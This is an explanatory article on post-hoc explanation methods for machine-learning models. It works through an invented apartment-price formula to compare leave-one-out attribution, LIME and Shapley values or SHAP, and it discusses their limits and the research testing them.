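# Explanation methods for black-box machine-learning models and the two main benefits claimed for them

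## What an explanation method adds to a prediction

Machine learning derives a prediction rule from examples, so nobody has to write the rule by hand. A developer who wants to predict apartment prices collects records of past sales and runs a program that adjusts a formula until its outputs come close to the recorded prices. The finished formula is the model. A feature is one of its inputs, such as the floor area or whether there is a park nearby, and a prediction is the price it returns for one apartment. Other models sort things into categories, and their features may be the words of an email or the patches of a photograph.

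Some models are short formulas, but others, especially deep neural networks, contain millions of numbers. A person can see every number and still not know why the model valued one apartment at 300,000 euros and the next at 310,000. Researchers call such a model a black box. In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) applies the term both to models that are too complicated for anyone to follow and to models that a company keeps secret. A property website's price estimator could be a black box for either reason, since even a short formula is hidden from outsiders if the company does not publish it.

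A post-hoc explanation method leaves a finished model unchanged and computes an extra statement about what the model does, for instance that a nearby park added 80,000 euros to a predicted price and the small floor area subtracted 60,000. A statement like this, with one number for each feature, is called a feature attribution. The research field around such methods is called explainable AI, or XAI, and it began to grow quickly around 2015, according to the introduction to Christoph Molnar's textbook *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2025).

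### Models that people can read directly

An alternative to post-hoc explanation is to train a model that needs no separate explanation. Guidotti, Monreale and colleagues (2018), in *A Survey Of Methods For Explaining Black Box Models*, list decision trees, rules and linear models as the kinds that researchers usually accept as readable. A decision tree for apartment prices might split first on whether the area exceeds 60 square metres, then on whether there is a park, and give a price at the end of each branch. A linear model adds a fixed amount per square metre and another fixed amount for a park. In both cases the model is its own explanation, so the explanation always matches the model.

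Rudin thinks high-stakes decisions call for models of this kind. One of her arguments is that an explanation that matched a black box everywhere could replace it, so an explanation of a real black box must be wrong somewhere, and its reader does not know where. She also disputes that readable models have to be less accurate, at least for tabular data with meaningful features. In a project to predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms her team tried on a fixed dataset differed by at most 1% in performance, but the ability to interpret the results and reprocess the data brought significant gains. Her best-known case is COMPAS, a proprietary score of the risk of re-arrest that US courts were using in bail and parole decisions. It needs more than 130 inputs, and she reports that three if-then rules about age, sex and past offences are just as accurate.

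The logical argument applies most strongly to explanations designed to imitate the whole model. An attribution for one apartment covers much less. It can be exact about why one price differs from another and still leave out nearly everything else about the model, which is more a reason to interpret it narrowly than to discard it.

Biecek and Samek (2024), in *Position*, call the split between transparent and black-box models false and harmful. They say a linear model or a tree becomes hard to analyse with as few as ten parameters, and the label "transparent" can suggest that a model is free of bias when it is not. In their view, explanation methods are useful for both kinds of model. Anyone trying to understand a method can therefore apply it to a model small enough to check by hand.

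### The apartment example

Molnar's chapter *Shapley Values* describes an apartment of 50 square metres on the second floor, with a park nearby and a ban on cats. A model predicts a price of 300,000 euros for it, against an average prediction of 310,000, and the task is to say how much each feature contributed to the difference. Molnar gives no formula for the model. The adaptation below drops the floor, compares the apartment with one other apartment instead of an average, and supplies a formula. The formula and its figures are pure invention and describe no real housing market. In thousands of euros:

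price = 100 + 3 × area + 80 × park − 10 × cat ban − 20 × park × cat ban

Area is in square metres. Park is 1 if a park is nearby and 0 otherwise, and cat ban is coded the same way.

| | Area | Park | Cat ban | Predicted price |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Apartment to explain | 50 | 1 | 1 | 100 + 150 + 80 − 10 − 20 = 300 |
| Reference apartment | 70 | 0 | 0 | 100 + 210 = 310 |

A prediction is compared with a reference, which can be a single input, as in the apartment example, or a whole dataset. The reference also supplies the replacement values when a method "removes" a feature. Removing the park from the apartment means setting park to the reference value of 0.

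The explanation depends a good deal on the choice of reference. If the reference had been an apartment of 50 square metres with a park and no cat ban, its price would have been 330, and the whole difference of −30 would have come from the ban, with none from area or park. *Shapley Values* gives an example with real data. A random forest, a model that pools the outputs of many decision trees, gave a male Adelie penguin a low probability of being female. Molnar compared this prediction first with those for penguins of all species and then with those for other Adelies only. Although the model and the penguin were the same, the second comparison gave a different explanation from the first, with body weight as the reason for the low probability.

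### The part of the split that nobody disputes

Suppose for a moment that the model lacked its last term, the one that multiplies park by cat ban. The apartment would then cost 320 and the reference apartment still 310, a difference of +10. For a linear model of this kind there is a simple rule:

contribution of a feature = weight × (value − reference value)

The area contributes 3 × (50 − 70) = −60, the park 80 × (1 − 0) = +80, and the cat ban −10 × (1 − 0) = −10. These add up to +10, as they should. When the reference is a whole dataset, each feature's average replaces its reference value. *Shapley Values* shows by summing the terms that the contributions then add up to the prediction minus the average prediction.

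This split is undisputed because each feature has the same effect whatever the values of the others. Having 20 square metres less lowers the price by 60 with or without a park, so the order in which one changes the features doesn't matter. The area's contribution is −60 even though every additional square metre raises the price in this model. The minus sign means that this apartment is smaller than the reference apartment, not that floor area lowers prices.

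The rule also shows how small the difference between a readable model and a post-hoc explanation can be. *Methods Overview* points out that multiplying the coefficients of a linear regression by the feature values and subtracting the average effects gives Shapley values, which most people would consider a post-hoc explanation.

### The twenty thousand euros without an owner

With the last term back in place, the difference to explain is −10 and the three contributions still add up to +10. The missing −20 comes from an interaction, which means that the effect of one feature depends on the value of another. The prices of four apartments of 50 square metres make it visible:

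| | Cats allowed | Cats banned |
|---|---|---|
| No park | 250 | 240 |
| Park | 330 | 300 |

A cat ban subtracts 10 where there is no park and 30 where there is one. A park adds 80 if cats are allowed and 60 if they are not. In a similar example about houses in the chapter *Feature Interaction*, a good location adds 50,000 and a large house adds 100,000, but the two together add 250,000, so the combination accounts for the extra 100,000.

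An attribution can assign the −20 in several ways. The model predicts 250 for an apartment with 50 square metres, no park and no ban, and 300 once both the park and the ban are added. If the park is added first, it adds 80 and the ban then subtracts 30, so the −20 is assigned to the ban. If the ban is added first, it subtracts 10 and the park then adds 60, so the −20 is assigned to the park. Both calculations are correct for the same model, and nothing in the formula favours either. One could also divide the −20 between the park and the ban, or report it as a separate item and give up on having one number per feature.

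Explanation methods use different rules to divide the joint effects of features among them. LIME fits a simple model to the predictions around one input, while Shapley values average a feature's contribution over every order in which the features could be added. With three features and one interaction, the methods differ only slightly. But the complex models that people want explained tend to contain many interactions, so their attributions partly measure the model and partly reflect the chosen rule for dividing joint effects.

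### Local, global and model-agnostic explanations

The explanations computed so far are local because they concern one apartment. A global explanation summarises the model over many inputs, for example by showing that floor area moves the predicted price more than any other feature across all listings in a city. Guidotti and colleagues call a model globally interpretable only when a person can follow its entire logic, a standard that few summaries of a black box would meet. Local results do not necessarily apply to other cases, because the effect of a feature can depend on the others. The cat ban, for instance, lowers the predicted price three times as much when a park is nearby.

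A method is model-agnostic if it needs only the model's inputs and outputs. Somebody who had never seen the apartment formula could enter the four combinations of park and cat ban into the estimator and discover the interaction by comparing the four prices. *Methods Overview* describes the general recipe as changing some data, collecting the model's predictions for the changed data, and aggregating the results. Such methods work on any type of model, including a secret one if its owner lets people query it. Model-specific methods need access to the model's internals, such as the weights of a neural network.

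### Two claimed benefits

According to the systematic review *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2020), Adadi and Berrada's influential survey *Peeking Inside the Black-Box* (2018) gives four reasons for wanting explanations: to justify decisions, to control a system by finding its flaws, to improve its accuracy and efficiency, and to discover new knowledge. Molnar's chapter *Goals of Interpretability* reduces these to three (improve, justify, discover) by counting control as part of improvement. One use of explanations is therefore to justify decisions to the people they affect, such as a loan applicant who wants to contest a refusal.

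The other goals correspond to the two benefits discussed here, fault-finding and knowledge extraction. Explanations let developers and auditors see that a model relies on something it should not, or that its training data are biased, so that they can repair the model or the data. They also let people learn relationships new to them that the model has picked up from data. Biecek and Samek give both benefits as reasons to "question" a model, and they distinguish this work from explanations for customers or patients, who mostly want something easy to understand.

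Fault-finding matters because ordinary testing can miss faults. For example, the price estimator might raise its estimate whenever a certain agency uploads the listing, because that agency happened to handle expensive apartments in the training data. Test listings from the same years will contain the same pattern, so the estimator will do well on them. *Introduction* mentions a real whale-call detector that relied on artifacts in the audio files, a flaw that did not lower its test performance.

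Some examples of knowledge extraction are close to the apartment model. In *Interpretable machine learning for real estate market analysis*, Lorenz et al. (2022) applied explanation methods to models of residential rents to show how the influence of housing characteristics and their interactions changes over time. They suggest investors could use this information. *Goals of Interpretability* cites a study in which Zhang and colleagues trained random forests to predict almond orchard yields, then extracted how fertiliser affects the prediction.

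### Claims about the model and claims about the world

To say that a feature "affects the prediction" is to make a claim about the model. In the apartment example, anyone with access to the model can check whether the cat ban lowers the predicted price by changing that one input and running the model again. But querying the model can't establish that lifting the ban would raise the price buyers actually pay, because that depends on the buyers.

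An accurate explanation of a model can easily be misleading about the world. Suppose that cat bans are common in old buildings, that buyers pay less for old buildings, and that the data doesn't include the building's age. A model may then use the cat ban as a sign of age. An attribution of −10 to the ban would describe the model correctly, but an owner who lifted the ban would not get a better price. *Methods Overview* describes a series of layers in which the world produces data, a model learns from the data, and an explanation describes the model. Rudin likewise notes that "explanation" in this field refers to how a model works, not how the world works.

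An explanation needs only to be true of the model to help an auditor find faults. An auditor would want to know that the model uses a cat ban as a stand-in for old age, because this is where the model does not match the market. Recognising the fault takes some knowledge of apartments, but that knowledge comes from outside the explanation. The explanation can, however, be wrong about the model. Rudin describes a hypothetical explanation of a re-arrest model that uses race to reproduce the model's outputs, although the model uses only age and criminal history. Because race correlates with both in the data, the explanation reproduces the outputs fairly accurately, and an auditor who trusted it would wrongly conclude that the model uses race directly.

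Extracting knowledge from a model requires an explanation that is true of the model and a model that is right about the world. The literature is not always clear about this. *The role of explainability in creating trustworthy artificial intelligence for health care* (2020) summarises Adadi and Berrada's aim of discovery as insight from studying "learned prediction strategies", which are properties of a model. *The role of causality in explainable artificial intelligence* (2023) describes the same aim as learning about relationships and patterns from machines, which sounds more like insight into the world. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* warns that models trained on data exploit associations and cannot guarantee that any of them is causal. Someone extracting knowledge is also less able than an auditor to notice a mistake, because the auditor can check the explanation against what is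 already known about apartments, while a really new relationship has no established knowledge to check it against.

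## Removing features and fitting a simple local model

The most direct way to measure what a feature contributes is to remove it, leaving the other features alone, and see how the prediction changes:

contribution of a feature = prediction − prediction with that feature at its reference value

| Feature removed | New predicted price | Contribution |
|---|---|---|
| Area (50 becomes 70) | 360 | 300 − 360 = −60 |
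| Park (1 becomes 0) | 240 | 300 − 240 = +60 |
| Cat ban (1 becomes 0) | 330 | 300 − 330 = −30 |

These contributions add up to −30, although the apartment is only 10 cheaper than the reference apartment. The extra −20 comes from the interaction between the park and the cat ban, which this method counts twice. The model subtracts 20 only when an apartment has both, so removing either one cancels the subtraction. The park therefore gets 80 − 20 = 60 and the ban gets −10 − 20 = −30.

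One can also start from the reference apartment and give it just one of the other apartment's features at a time. The area then contributes −60, the park +80 and the ban −10. These sum to +10, which leaves out the interaction between park and ban because the two never occur together. *InstaSHAP* (2025) calls the two procedures "leave-one-out" and "leave-one-in" and notes that each can miss interactions when used alone.

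Removing features one at a time can even make an important pair of features look irrelevant. A model might add 20 to its prediction if an apartment has a balcony, a terrace or both. If an apartment has both, removing either one changes nothing because the other is still there. Each feature's contribution therefore comes out as zero, although together they add 20.

The method is still popular because it needs only one extra prediction per feature, whereas trying every combination of d features takes 2 to the power of d predictions, which is over a billion for 30 features. The version for images, called occlusion, slides a blank patch across a photograph and records how much the prediction drops at each position. *Explaining by Removing* (2020) finds 26 explanation methods that work by removing features. They differ in how they remove a feature, which model output they measure, and how they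 summarize the results. One of them is LIME, which removes features in many combinations.

### How LIME works

*Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME (Local Interpretable Model-agnostic Explanations). LIME fits a surrogate, a simple model that imitates the black box near one input, and presents the surrogate's coefficients as the explanation.

LIME first represents the input as a set of on/off switches that a person can understand. For a text, each switch shows whether a word is present or deleted, even if the black box works with long lists of numbers derived from the words. For a photograph, each switch shows whether a patch of similar pixels is visible or greyed out. For the apartment, "on" can mean the apartment's own value of a feature and "off" the reference value.

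LIME then creates variations of the input by switching off random selections of features. The number of features it keeps is also random, so some variations resemble the original and others have lost nearly all their features. LIME turns each variation back into a full input, such as a text with words missing, and runs the black box on it to get a prediction. It gives more weight to variations that are closer to the original.

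Finally, LIME looks for the simple model g that makes the following sum as small as possible:

Σ π(z) × (f(z) − g(z′))² + Ω(g)

Here f is the black box, z is one variation written as a full input and z′ is the same variation written as switches. The squared term measures how far the surrogate's prediction is from the black box's, and π(z) is the weight, which makes mistakes on close variations count more. The last term, Ω(g), penalises complexity. Ribeiro and colleagues use linear models for g and limit them to K features by making Ω infinite for any surrogate with more. Finding the best K features exactly would take too long, so LIME selects them with Lasso, a form of regression that pushes weak coefficients to zero, and then fits the coefficients of the selected features by weighted least squares.

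A user must supply the model, the input and its on/off version, the rule for computing weights, the number of variations N, and the length K of the explanation. In 2016, with N = 5,000, explaining one prediction took under three seconds on a laptop for a random forest with 1,000 trees, and about ten minutes for Google's Inception image network.

The public LIME software treats tables of numbers somewhat differently (Garreau and von Luxburg, 2020, *Looking Deeper into Tabular LIME*). By default it divides each numerical feature into four ranges with equal shares of the data. A feature's switch is on if the variation falls into the same range as the original, so an explanation might read "an area between 45 and 60 square metres lowers the price". Garreau and von Luxburg show that two inputs whose features fall in the same ranges get the same explanation, apart from random noise. Apartments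 of 59 and 61 square metres, which fall in different ranges, can get completely different explanations.

### LIME on the apartment

With three features there are only eight combinations, so one can query the model on all of them instead of sampling at random, and there is no need to limit the number of features. The table gives the model's prices and those from two linear surrogates. One weights all eight combinations equally, and the other puts almost all its weight on the apartment itself and its three nearest neighbours, the combinations with a single feature switched off.

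| Area | Park | Cat ban | Model | Surrogate, equal weights | Surrogate, concentrated weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| on | on | on | 300 | 305 | 300 |
| off | on | on | 360 | 365 | 360 |
| on | off | on | 240 | 235 | 240 |
| on | on | off | 330 | 325 | 330 |
| off | off | on | 300 | 295 | 300 |
| off | on | off | 390 | 385 | 390 |
| on | off | off | 250 | 255 | 270 |
| off | off | off | 310 | 315 | 330 |

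With equal weights, the surrogate is 315 − 60 × area + 70 × park − 20 × cat ban, where each feature is 1 when on and 0 when off. The park's +70 is the average of the 80 it adds without a ban and the 60 it adds with one. The surrogate's price for the apartment is 305, while the model's is 300, and the surrogate is also off by 5 for every other combination. No linear model can do better overall, because a sum of separate effects cannot reproduce the interaction between the park and the cat ban.

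With concentrated weights, the surrogate becomes 330 − 60 × area + 60 × park − 30 × cat ban. Its coefficients match the contributions found by removing one feature at a time. *Explaining by Removing* treats single removals as LIME with such a weighting rule. The surrogate now matches the model's price for the apartment exactly, but its price for an apartment with neither a park nor a cat ban is 20 too high.

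Both surrogates describe the same model correctly. The +60 figure is the right one for someone who wants to know what this apartment would lose without its park. The +70 figure is less specific, since it measures what a park is worth in apartments more or less like this one.

### How near is near?

A parameter called the kernel width controls how quickly the weights fall as variations differ more from the original. In the software for tabular data, the weight is exp(−k / 2ν²), where k is the number of features switched off and ν is the kernel width. A large ν makes all the weights nearly equal, and a small ν gives most of the weight to the variations closest to the original.

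Published descriptions of the default disagree slightly. Garreau and von Luxburg give √(0.75 × d) for d features, whereas *Beyond Linear Surrogates* (2025) gives 0.75 × √d. For three features that makes 1.5 or 1.3. Applied to the eight combinations, the two values lead to the same explanation after rounding:

| Kernel width | Area | Park | Cat ban | Surrogate's price for the apartment |
|---|---|---|---|---|
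| Very large | −60 | +70 | −20 | 305 |
| Default (1.3 or 1.5) | −60 | +69 | −21 | 304 |
| 0.5 | −60 | +62 | −28 | 300 |
| Close to zero | −60 | +60 | −30 | 300 |

The area's contribution does not depend on the width because the area does not interact with the other features. As the width shrinks, the sum of the three contributions moves from −10 to −30, and nothing in LIME's objective makes it match the actual difference of −10.

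The differences are small here because the model has a single modest interaction, but Garreau and von Luxburg prove that for some models a coefficient can be zero at a particular kernel width, so that a feature looks irrelevant at that width and relevant at others. Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, describe the choice of neighbourhood as a modelling assumption. That seems right, because the apartment model doesn't determine how different another apartment can be and still count as nearby. A LIME explanation is therefore hard to interpret without its kernel width, and an easy precaution is to change the width and see whether the main features stay the same.

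A very small width is also risky because most random variations then have weights close to zero, so the surrogate depends on the few near the original. According to Garreau and von Luxburg, the number of samples needed for a reliable result can become impractical once the width is below 1 and there are more than about ten features.

### Unstable samples and poor local fits

LIME picks its variations at random, so two runs on the same input can give different explanations. Ribeiro and colleagues expected the weighting to make the method fairly robust to this noise, but *Regional Explanations* (2026) lists instability between runs among LIME's main limitations, along with the difficulty of choosing a width when there are many features. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* (2026) lists the same two problems. Garreau and von Luxburg usually repeat each explanation 100 times and show the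 spread. They also prove that the coefficients approach fixed values as the number of samples grows, so a user with enough computing time can remove most of this noise.

More samples do not help if a straight line is the wrong shape. Ribeiro and colleagues acknowledge that a model may be so non-linear around an input that no linear explanation is faithful. They suggest measuring how well the surrogate fits the variations and showing the result to the user. In the apartment example, this would reveal the error of 5. Other papers use more flexible surrogates. *Beyond Linear Surrogates* fits curves instead of lines and reports smaller and less variable errors than LIME on diabetes and wine datasets. *Enhancing LIME using Neural Decision Trees* uses decision trees. Curves and trees both lose some of the simplicity that makes one number per feature attractive.

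The model's reason may also be something the switches cannot represent. Ribeiro and colleagues give the example of a model that labels sepia-toned photographs as "retro". The brown tint is everywhere in the picture, but LIME can only switch patches on and off. It will still return a list of patches with coefficients, none of which identifies the colour as the reason. A user who sees a highlighted face or car might conclude that the model responds to old-fashioned faces or cars. This failure is more worrying than instability because running the method again will not expose it.

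### Tests on models with known answers

Nobody knows the correct explanation for a real black box's prediction, so researchers test explanation methods on models they can read. Ribeiro and colleagues tested LIME this way on 2,000 book reviews and 2,000 DVD reviews. They trained logistic regressions and decision trees to tell positive reviews from negative ones, and restricted both so that no prediction used more than ten words. They then checked how many of the words the classifier used appeared in LIME's ten-word explanation. On average, LIME recovered more than 90% of them for both types of classifier and both sets of reviews.

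The same test included a greedy method that deletes the most influential words one by one until the prediction changes. It did much worse than LIME on decision trees because deleting a single word often had no effect, as in the example of the balcony and the terrace. This is good evidence that removing features in combinations is worth the extra computation.

But the 2016 test measured only which features appear in an explanation, not the accuracy of the numbers attached to them. All the explanations of the apartment given so far would score 100% on this test, including the ones that add up to −30. The task also suited LIME unusually well, because the classifiers worked with the presence or absence of words, as LIME's switches do.

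Later tests compare the numbers as well. *Evaluating Local Explanations using White-box Models* (2021) proposes using the internal scores of two readable types of classifier as the correct answers. Carmichael and Scheirer (2023), in *How Well Do Feature-Additive Explainers Explain Feature-Additive Predictors?*, also include interactions. Their models are sums of terms that each involve one feature or a small group, so the contribution of every term is known. If a term involves two features, they add up the two contributions in the explanation and compare the total with the true one, so an explanation is not penalized for dividing an interaction in an unusual way. In the apartment example, the park and the cat ban together contribute 80 − 10 − 20 = 50 relative to the reference. LIME gets this right with equal weights (70 − 20 = 50) but not with concentrated weights (60 − 30 = 30).

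Carmichael and Scheirer generated 2,000 artificial models and found that the errors of every method they tested grew with the number of features and the number and size of the interactions. LIME produced no explanation for a substantial portion of the models. Carmichael and Scheirer also trained models on real data. The table shows LIME's average error as a cosine distance, which is 0 if the contributions have the correct proportions and 1 if they are unrelated to the correct ones. Generalised additive models, in the middle column, add up one smooth curve for each term, and the neural networks have the same additive structure.

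| Data | Generalised additive model | Neural network |
|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices | 0.709 | 0.182 |
| COMPAS re-arrest data | 0.781 | 0.062 |
| FICO home-equity loans | 0.949 | 0.193 |

SHAP, a method based on Shapley values, had errors of at most 0.003 on the same models, so it was possible to pass the test.

Some of LIME's error may arise because Carmichael and Scheirer convert its coefficients into contributions by multiplying each one by the feature's value. If a model contained the square of the area, for example, this would give twice the true contribution even if LIME had found the slope exactly. The results are still a strong reason not to read LIME's numbers as amounts. They are consistent with Garreau and von Luxburg's proofs about the default software, which gives coefficients in the right proportions for linear models and ignores unused features apart from noise, but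 can produce misleading artefacts for models built from decision trees. On this evidence, LIME is better at finding which features matter than at measuring how much they matter.

### Inputs the model has never seen

Every method in this section relies on the model's predictions for altered inputs, which may be unlike anything in the training data. LIME's software for tables varies each feature independently, so it may produce a 20-square-metre apartment with six bedrooms for the model to price. The invented apartment formula gives a sensible price for any combination, but a model trained on real sales has had no similar examples to learn from. Reviews with half their words deleted and photographs full of grey patches cause the same problem.

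Researchers call the resulting distortion missingness bias. In *Missingness Bias Calibration in Feature Attribution Explanations*, Sridhar, Xue and Wong (2026) show it in a neural network that detects tumours in brain scans. The network correctly predicted "tumour" for a complete scan. When they blacked out parts of the scan unrelated to the tumour, it switched to "healthy", although the tumour was still visible. An explanation computed from these predictions would treat the irrelevant parts as evidence for a tumour. Blacking out patches shifted predictions towards "healthy" in general, so the errors were systematic.

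To measure the bias, Sridhar and colleagues compare how often a model predicts each class for complete inputs and for inputs with random parts missing. Their score is 0 if the frequencies are the same and rises as they diverge. They use it to compare several remedies on medical data:

- Replacing missing parts with something less conspicuous than black, such as the average pixel colour, lowered the score on one set of images from 0.170 to 0.097.
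- Changing the network so that it can accept missing patches gave 0.150 on those images. For one table of patient data, the built-in support for missing values in XGBoost, a widely used tree-based program, made matters worse and raised the score from 0.102 to 0.213.
- Retraining the model on inputs with missing parts worked very well for brain scans, with a score of 0.00067, but it is expensive and requires control over the model.
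- MCal, their own proposal, leaves the model alone and applies a linear correction to its output scores. They fit the correction so that the prediction for an incomplete input matches the original prediction for the complete one. It brought the two scores of 0.170 and 0.102 down to 0.0088 and about 0.00002.

For a model with two classes, MCal's correction consists of only six numbers, so it takes little computation. It needs access to the model's raw scores, which some commercial services do not provide. LIME then explains the corrected model rather than the original, which is fine if people will use the corrected model but less suitable if an auditor wants to know about the original.

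Other researchers have tried to make the altered inputs more realistic. *Photorealistic Inpainting for Perturbation-based Explanations in Ecological Monitoring* (2025) uses a second model to fill the gaps in wildlife images with plausible scenery. This keeps the images close to the training data, but the explanation then depends on what the second model generates. *Improving Perturbation-based Explanations by Understanding the Role of Uncertainty Calibration* (2025) reports more robust explanations after correcting models' confidence on altered inputs.

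It is hard to tell whether any of these remedies makes explanations more faithful. Sridhar and colleagues report that MCal improved LIME's rankings for brain scans, judging by whether the top-ranked features were enough to sustain the original prediction. But this test removes the remaining features, which gives a model corrected for missing parts an advantage whether or not the ranking is better. *Mask-Induced Displacement in Audio XAI via Logit Trajectory Decomposition* (2026) describes the general problem: these tests favour explanations that fill gaps in the same way as the test does, so almost any method can rank first under suitable settings. The paper therefore abandons faithfulness scores and directly studies how a model's output changes as more of the input is masked.

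## Dividing a prediction among features with Shapley values

Removing the apartment's features one at a time gave contributions that sum to −30, and adding them to the reference apartment one at a time gave a sum of +10. The actual difference is −10. Shapley values avoid this mismatch by averaging what each feature adds over all possible orders of adding the features. They come from cooperative game theory, the mathematics of groups whose members can earn more together than alone. Lloyd Shapley introduced them in 1953, according to Hart's encyclopedia article *Shapley Value* (2008).

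### Sharing a payout

Shapley asked how to divide a group's earnings among members who contributed different amounts. Lundberg and Lee (2017) give a simple example in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions*. Three men together receive a dollar for each question that the best of them answers correctly. They answer five, four and zero questions correctly, so they have $5 to divide.

The amount a man adds depends on who is already there. If the best man arrives before the second-best, he raises the payout from $0 to $5 and the second-best adds nothing. If the second-best arrives before him, the second-best adds $4 and the best man adds $1. Shapley's solution averages each man's contribution over all orders of arrival. The best man comes before the second-best in half of them, so he gets (5 + 1) / 2 = $3. The second-best gets (0 + 4) / 2 = $2, and the third man gets nothing.

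In game theory, a coalition is any subset of the players, and a player's marginal contribution is the amount the player adds by joining one. Shapley (1967), in *The "Value of the Game" as a Tool in Theoretical Economics*, describes a player's value as their expected marginal contribution to a coalition formed at random.

### Features as players

Statisticians first used Shapley values to divide the credit for how well a linear regression fits its data, as Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues (2020) recount in *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures*. Štrumbelj and Kononenko (2010) extended the idea to single predictions in *An Efficient Explanation of Individual Classifications using Game Theory*, according to the textbook chapter *Shapley Additive Explanations (SHAP) for Average Attributions*. In their method, the players are the feature values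 of one input, and the payout is the difference between its prediction and the reference prediction.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko wanted to fix the failure seen earlier with the balcony and terrace. With Shapley values, whichever comes first adds 20 and the other adds 0, so each gets the average, 10. An earlier version of their method trained a new model for every subset of features. The 2010 version keeps the finished model and fills in the missing features with other values, as the apartment example does.

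Let v(S) be the predicted price when the features in coalition S have the apartment's values and all others have the reference values. For a model with p features, the Shapley value of feature j is

φⱼ = Σ [s! × (p − s − 1)! / p!] × [v(S ∪ {j}) − v(S)]

The sum runs over all coalitions S that do not contain j, and s is the number of features in S. The second bracket is the marginal contribution of j to S. The first is the fraction of all orders in which exactly the features in S come before j. For the park, the formula has four terms:

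| Features already added | Price without park | Price with park | Park adds | Weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 310 | 390 | +80 | 1/3 |
| Area | 250 | 330 | +80 | 1/6 |
| Cat ban | 300 | 360 | +60 | 1/6 |
| Area and cat ban | 240 | 300 | +60 | 1/3 |

The weighted sum for the park is 26.7 + 13.3 + 10 + 20 = +70. The cat ban adds −10 to the two coalitions without the park and −30 to the two with it. Each pair has a total weight of 1/2, so the ban gets −20. The area adds −60 to every coalition, so it gets −60. The three values sum to −60 + 70 − 20 = −10, the difference between the two prices.

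The park would have had +80 and the ban −10 without the interaction, so each has taken on half of the −20. Štrumbelj and Kononenko prove that Shapley values always divide an interaction equally among the features involved, so each feature gets half if there are two and a third if there are three. They justify the equal split by arguing that the interaction would not exist if any one of the features were missing, so all are equally responsible.

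### The four properties

Other rules for dividing the −20 are easy to invent. The usual argument for Shapley's is that no other rule has all four of these properties:

| Property | In words | In symbols |
|---|---|---|
| Efficiency | The contributions add up to the prediction minus the reference prediction. | Σ φⱼ = v(all features) − v(none) |
| Symmetry | Two features that add the same amount to every coalition get the same contribution. | If v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S ∪ {k}) for every S without j and k, then φⱼ = φₖ |
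| Dummy | A feature that never changes the prediction gets zero. | If v(S ∪ {j}) = v(S) for every S, then φⱼ = 0 |
| Additivity | If a model is the sum of two models, each feature's contribution is the sum of its contributions to the two. | φⱼ(v + w) = φⱼ(v) + φⱼ(w) |

In the apartment model, the properties lead to a single answer. By additivity, we can treat each term of the formula as a separate model and add up the results. In the term 3 × area, the park and the ban are dummies and get zero, so by efficiency the area gets the whole −60. The same reasoning gives the park +80 and the ban −10 from their own terms. In the last term, −20 × park × cat ban, the area is a dummy. The park and the ban are symmetrical, because each adds −20 if the other is present and nothing otherwise. They must therefore split the −20 equally and get −10 each.

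### SHAP

Lundberg and Lee made Shapley values popular in machine learning under the name SHAP, for SHapley Additive exPlanations. *An unexpected unity among methods for interpreting model predictions* (2016) had already described the approach as an extension of Štrumbelj's method. Lundberg and Lee started from the observation that six existing methods, including LIME, all explain a prediction as a base value plus one number for each feature that is present.

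They then prove that, within this class, only Shapley values satisfy three conditions. The first, local accuracy, is the same as efficiency. Missingness requires features absent from the input to get zero. Consistency requires that if a model changes so that a feature adds at least as much to every coalition as before, the feature's contribution must not fall. A method in this class whose results differ from Shapley values must therefore violate local accuracy or consistency. LIME's default explanation of the apartment, for example, violates local accuracy because its surrogate predicts 304 instead of 300.

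The proof applies only after someone has defined v(S) by deciding how to handle the features outside the coalition. Sarpong and Commey say this is often the most consequential modelling choice in Shapley-based attribution. Two programs can compute correct Shapley values for the same prediction and still disagree because they fill in missing features differently.

### Computing the values for larger models

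An exact calculation requires v(S) for all 2^p coalitions of the p features, so adding one feature doubles the work. If the reference is a dataset, each v(S) is an average over many predictions. *Shapley Values* estimates that an exact solution is infeasible for 99.9% of real problems.

Štrumbelj and Kononenko approximate the values by Monte Carlo sampling, which replaces the full average with an average over random draws. For the park, one draw works as follows:

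1. Put the features in a random order and pick a reference apartment at random from the data.
2. Build an apartment with the explained apartment's values for the features that come before the park and the reference's values for the others, including the park.
3. Build a second apartment that is identical except that it has the explained apartment's value for the park.
4. Subtract the first predicted price from the second.

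Suppose a draw uses the order cat ban, park, area and the usual reference. The first apartment has 70 square metres, no park and a cat ban, and costs 300. The second is the same but has a park, and costs 360, so this draw gives the park +60. Other orders give +80, and the average approaches +70. After 100 draws, the average will usually be within 1 or 2 of +70.

For a classifier that outputs probabilities, Štrumbelj and Kononenko calculate that about 65,000 draws per feature are enough to bring 99% of contributions within 0.01 of their exact values. This worst-case figure does not depend on the number of features. In their tests, about 1,000 draws per feature gave a reasonably low error. On an ordinary laptop in 2010, most explanations took less than a minute, but one model with 279 features needed more than an hour.

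KernelSHAP, which Lundberg and Lee introduced, estimates the contributions of all features together. It fits a linear surrogate to the model's predictions, as LIME does, but with a different weight for each coalition:

weight = (p − 1) / [C(p, s) × s × (p − s)]

Here C(p, s) is the number of coalitions of size s. The weight is infinite for the empty coalition and the full one, so the surrogate must match the model exactly at the reference and the explained input. With 15 features, a coalition of one feature has a weight of 0.067 and a coalition of seven has a weight of 0.00004. A coalition of 14 has the same weight as a coalition of one, whereas LIME would give much more weight to the larger one.

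For the apartment, all six coalitions other than the empty and full ones have a weight of 1/3, and the surrogate is 310 − 60 × area + 70 × park − 20 × cat ban. It is exact for the apartment and the reference, and off by 10 for four of the other six combinations. LIME with equal weights gave the same three contributions only because the model has no interaction among all three features. LIME would assign each feature a quarter of such an interaction and leave out the remaining quarter, while Shapley values would assign each feature a third.

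In Lundberg and Lee's tests on two decision trees, KernelSHAP needed fewer model predictions than Monte Carlo sampling to reach a similar accuracy. However, it estimates a slightly different quantity from the one they first defined. According to *Algorithms to estimate Shapley value feature attributions* (2022), they initially defined v(S) as the expected prediction given the known features, which accounts for correlations between features. KernelSHAP instead fills in the missing features as if they were independent of the known ones, so it can combine values that never occur together.

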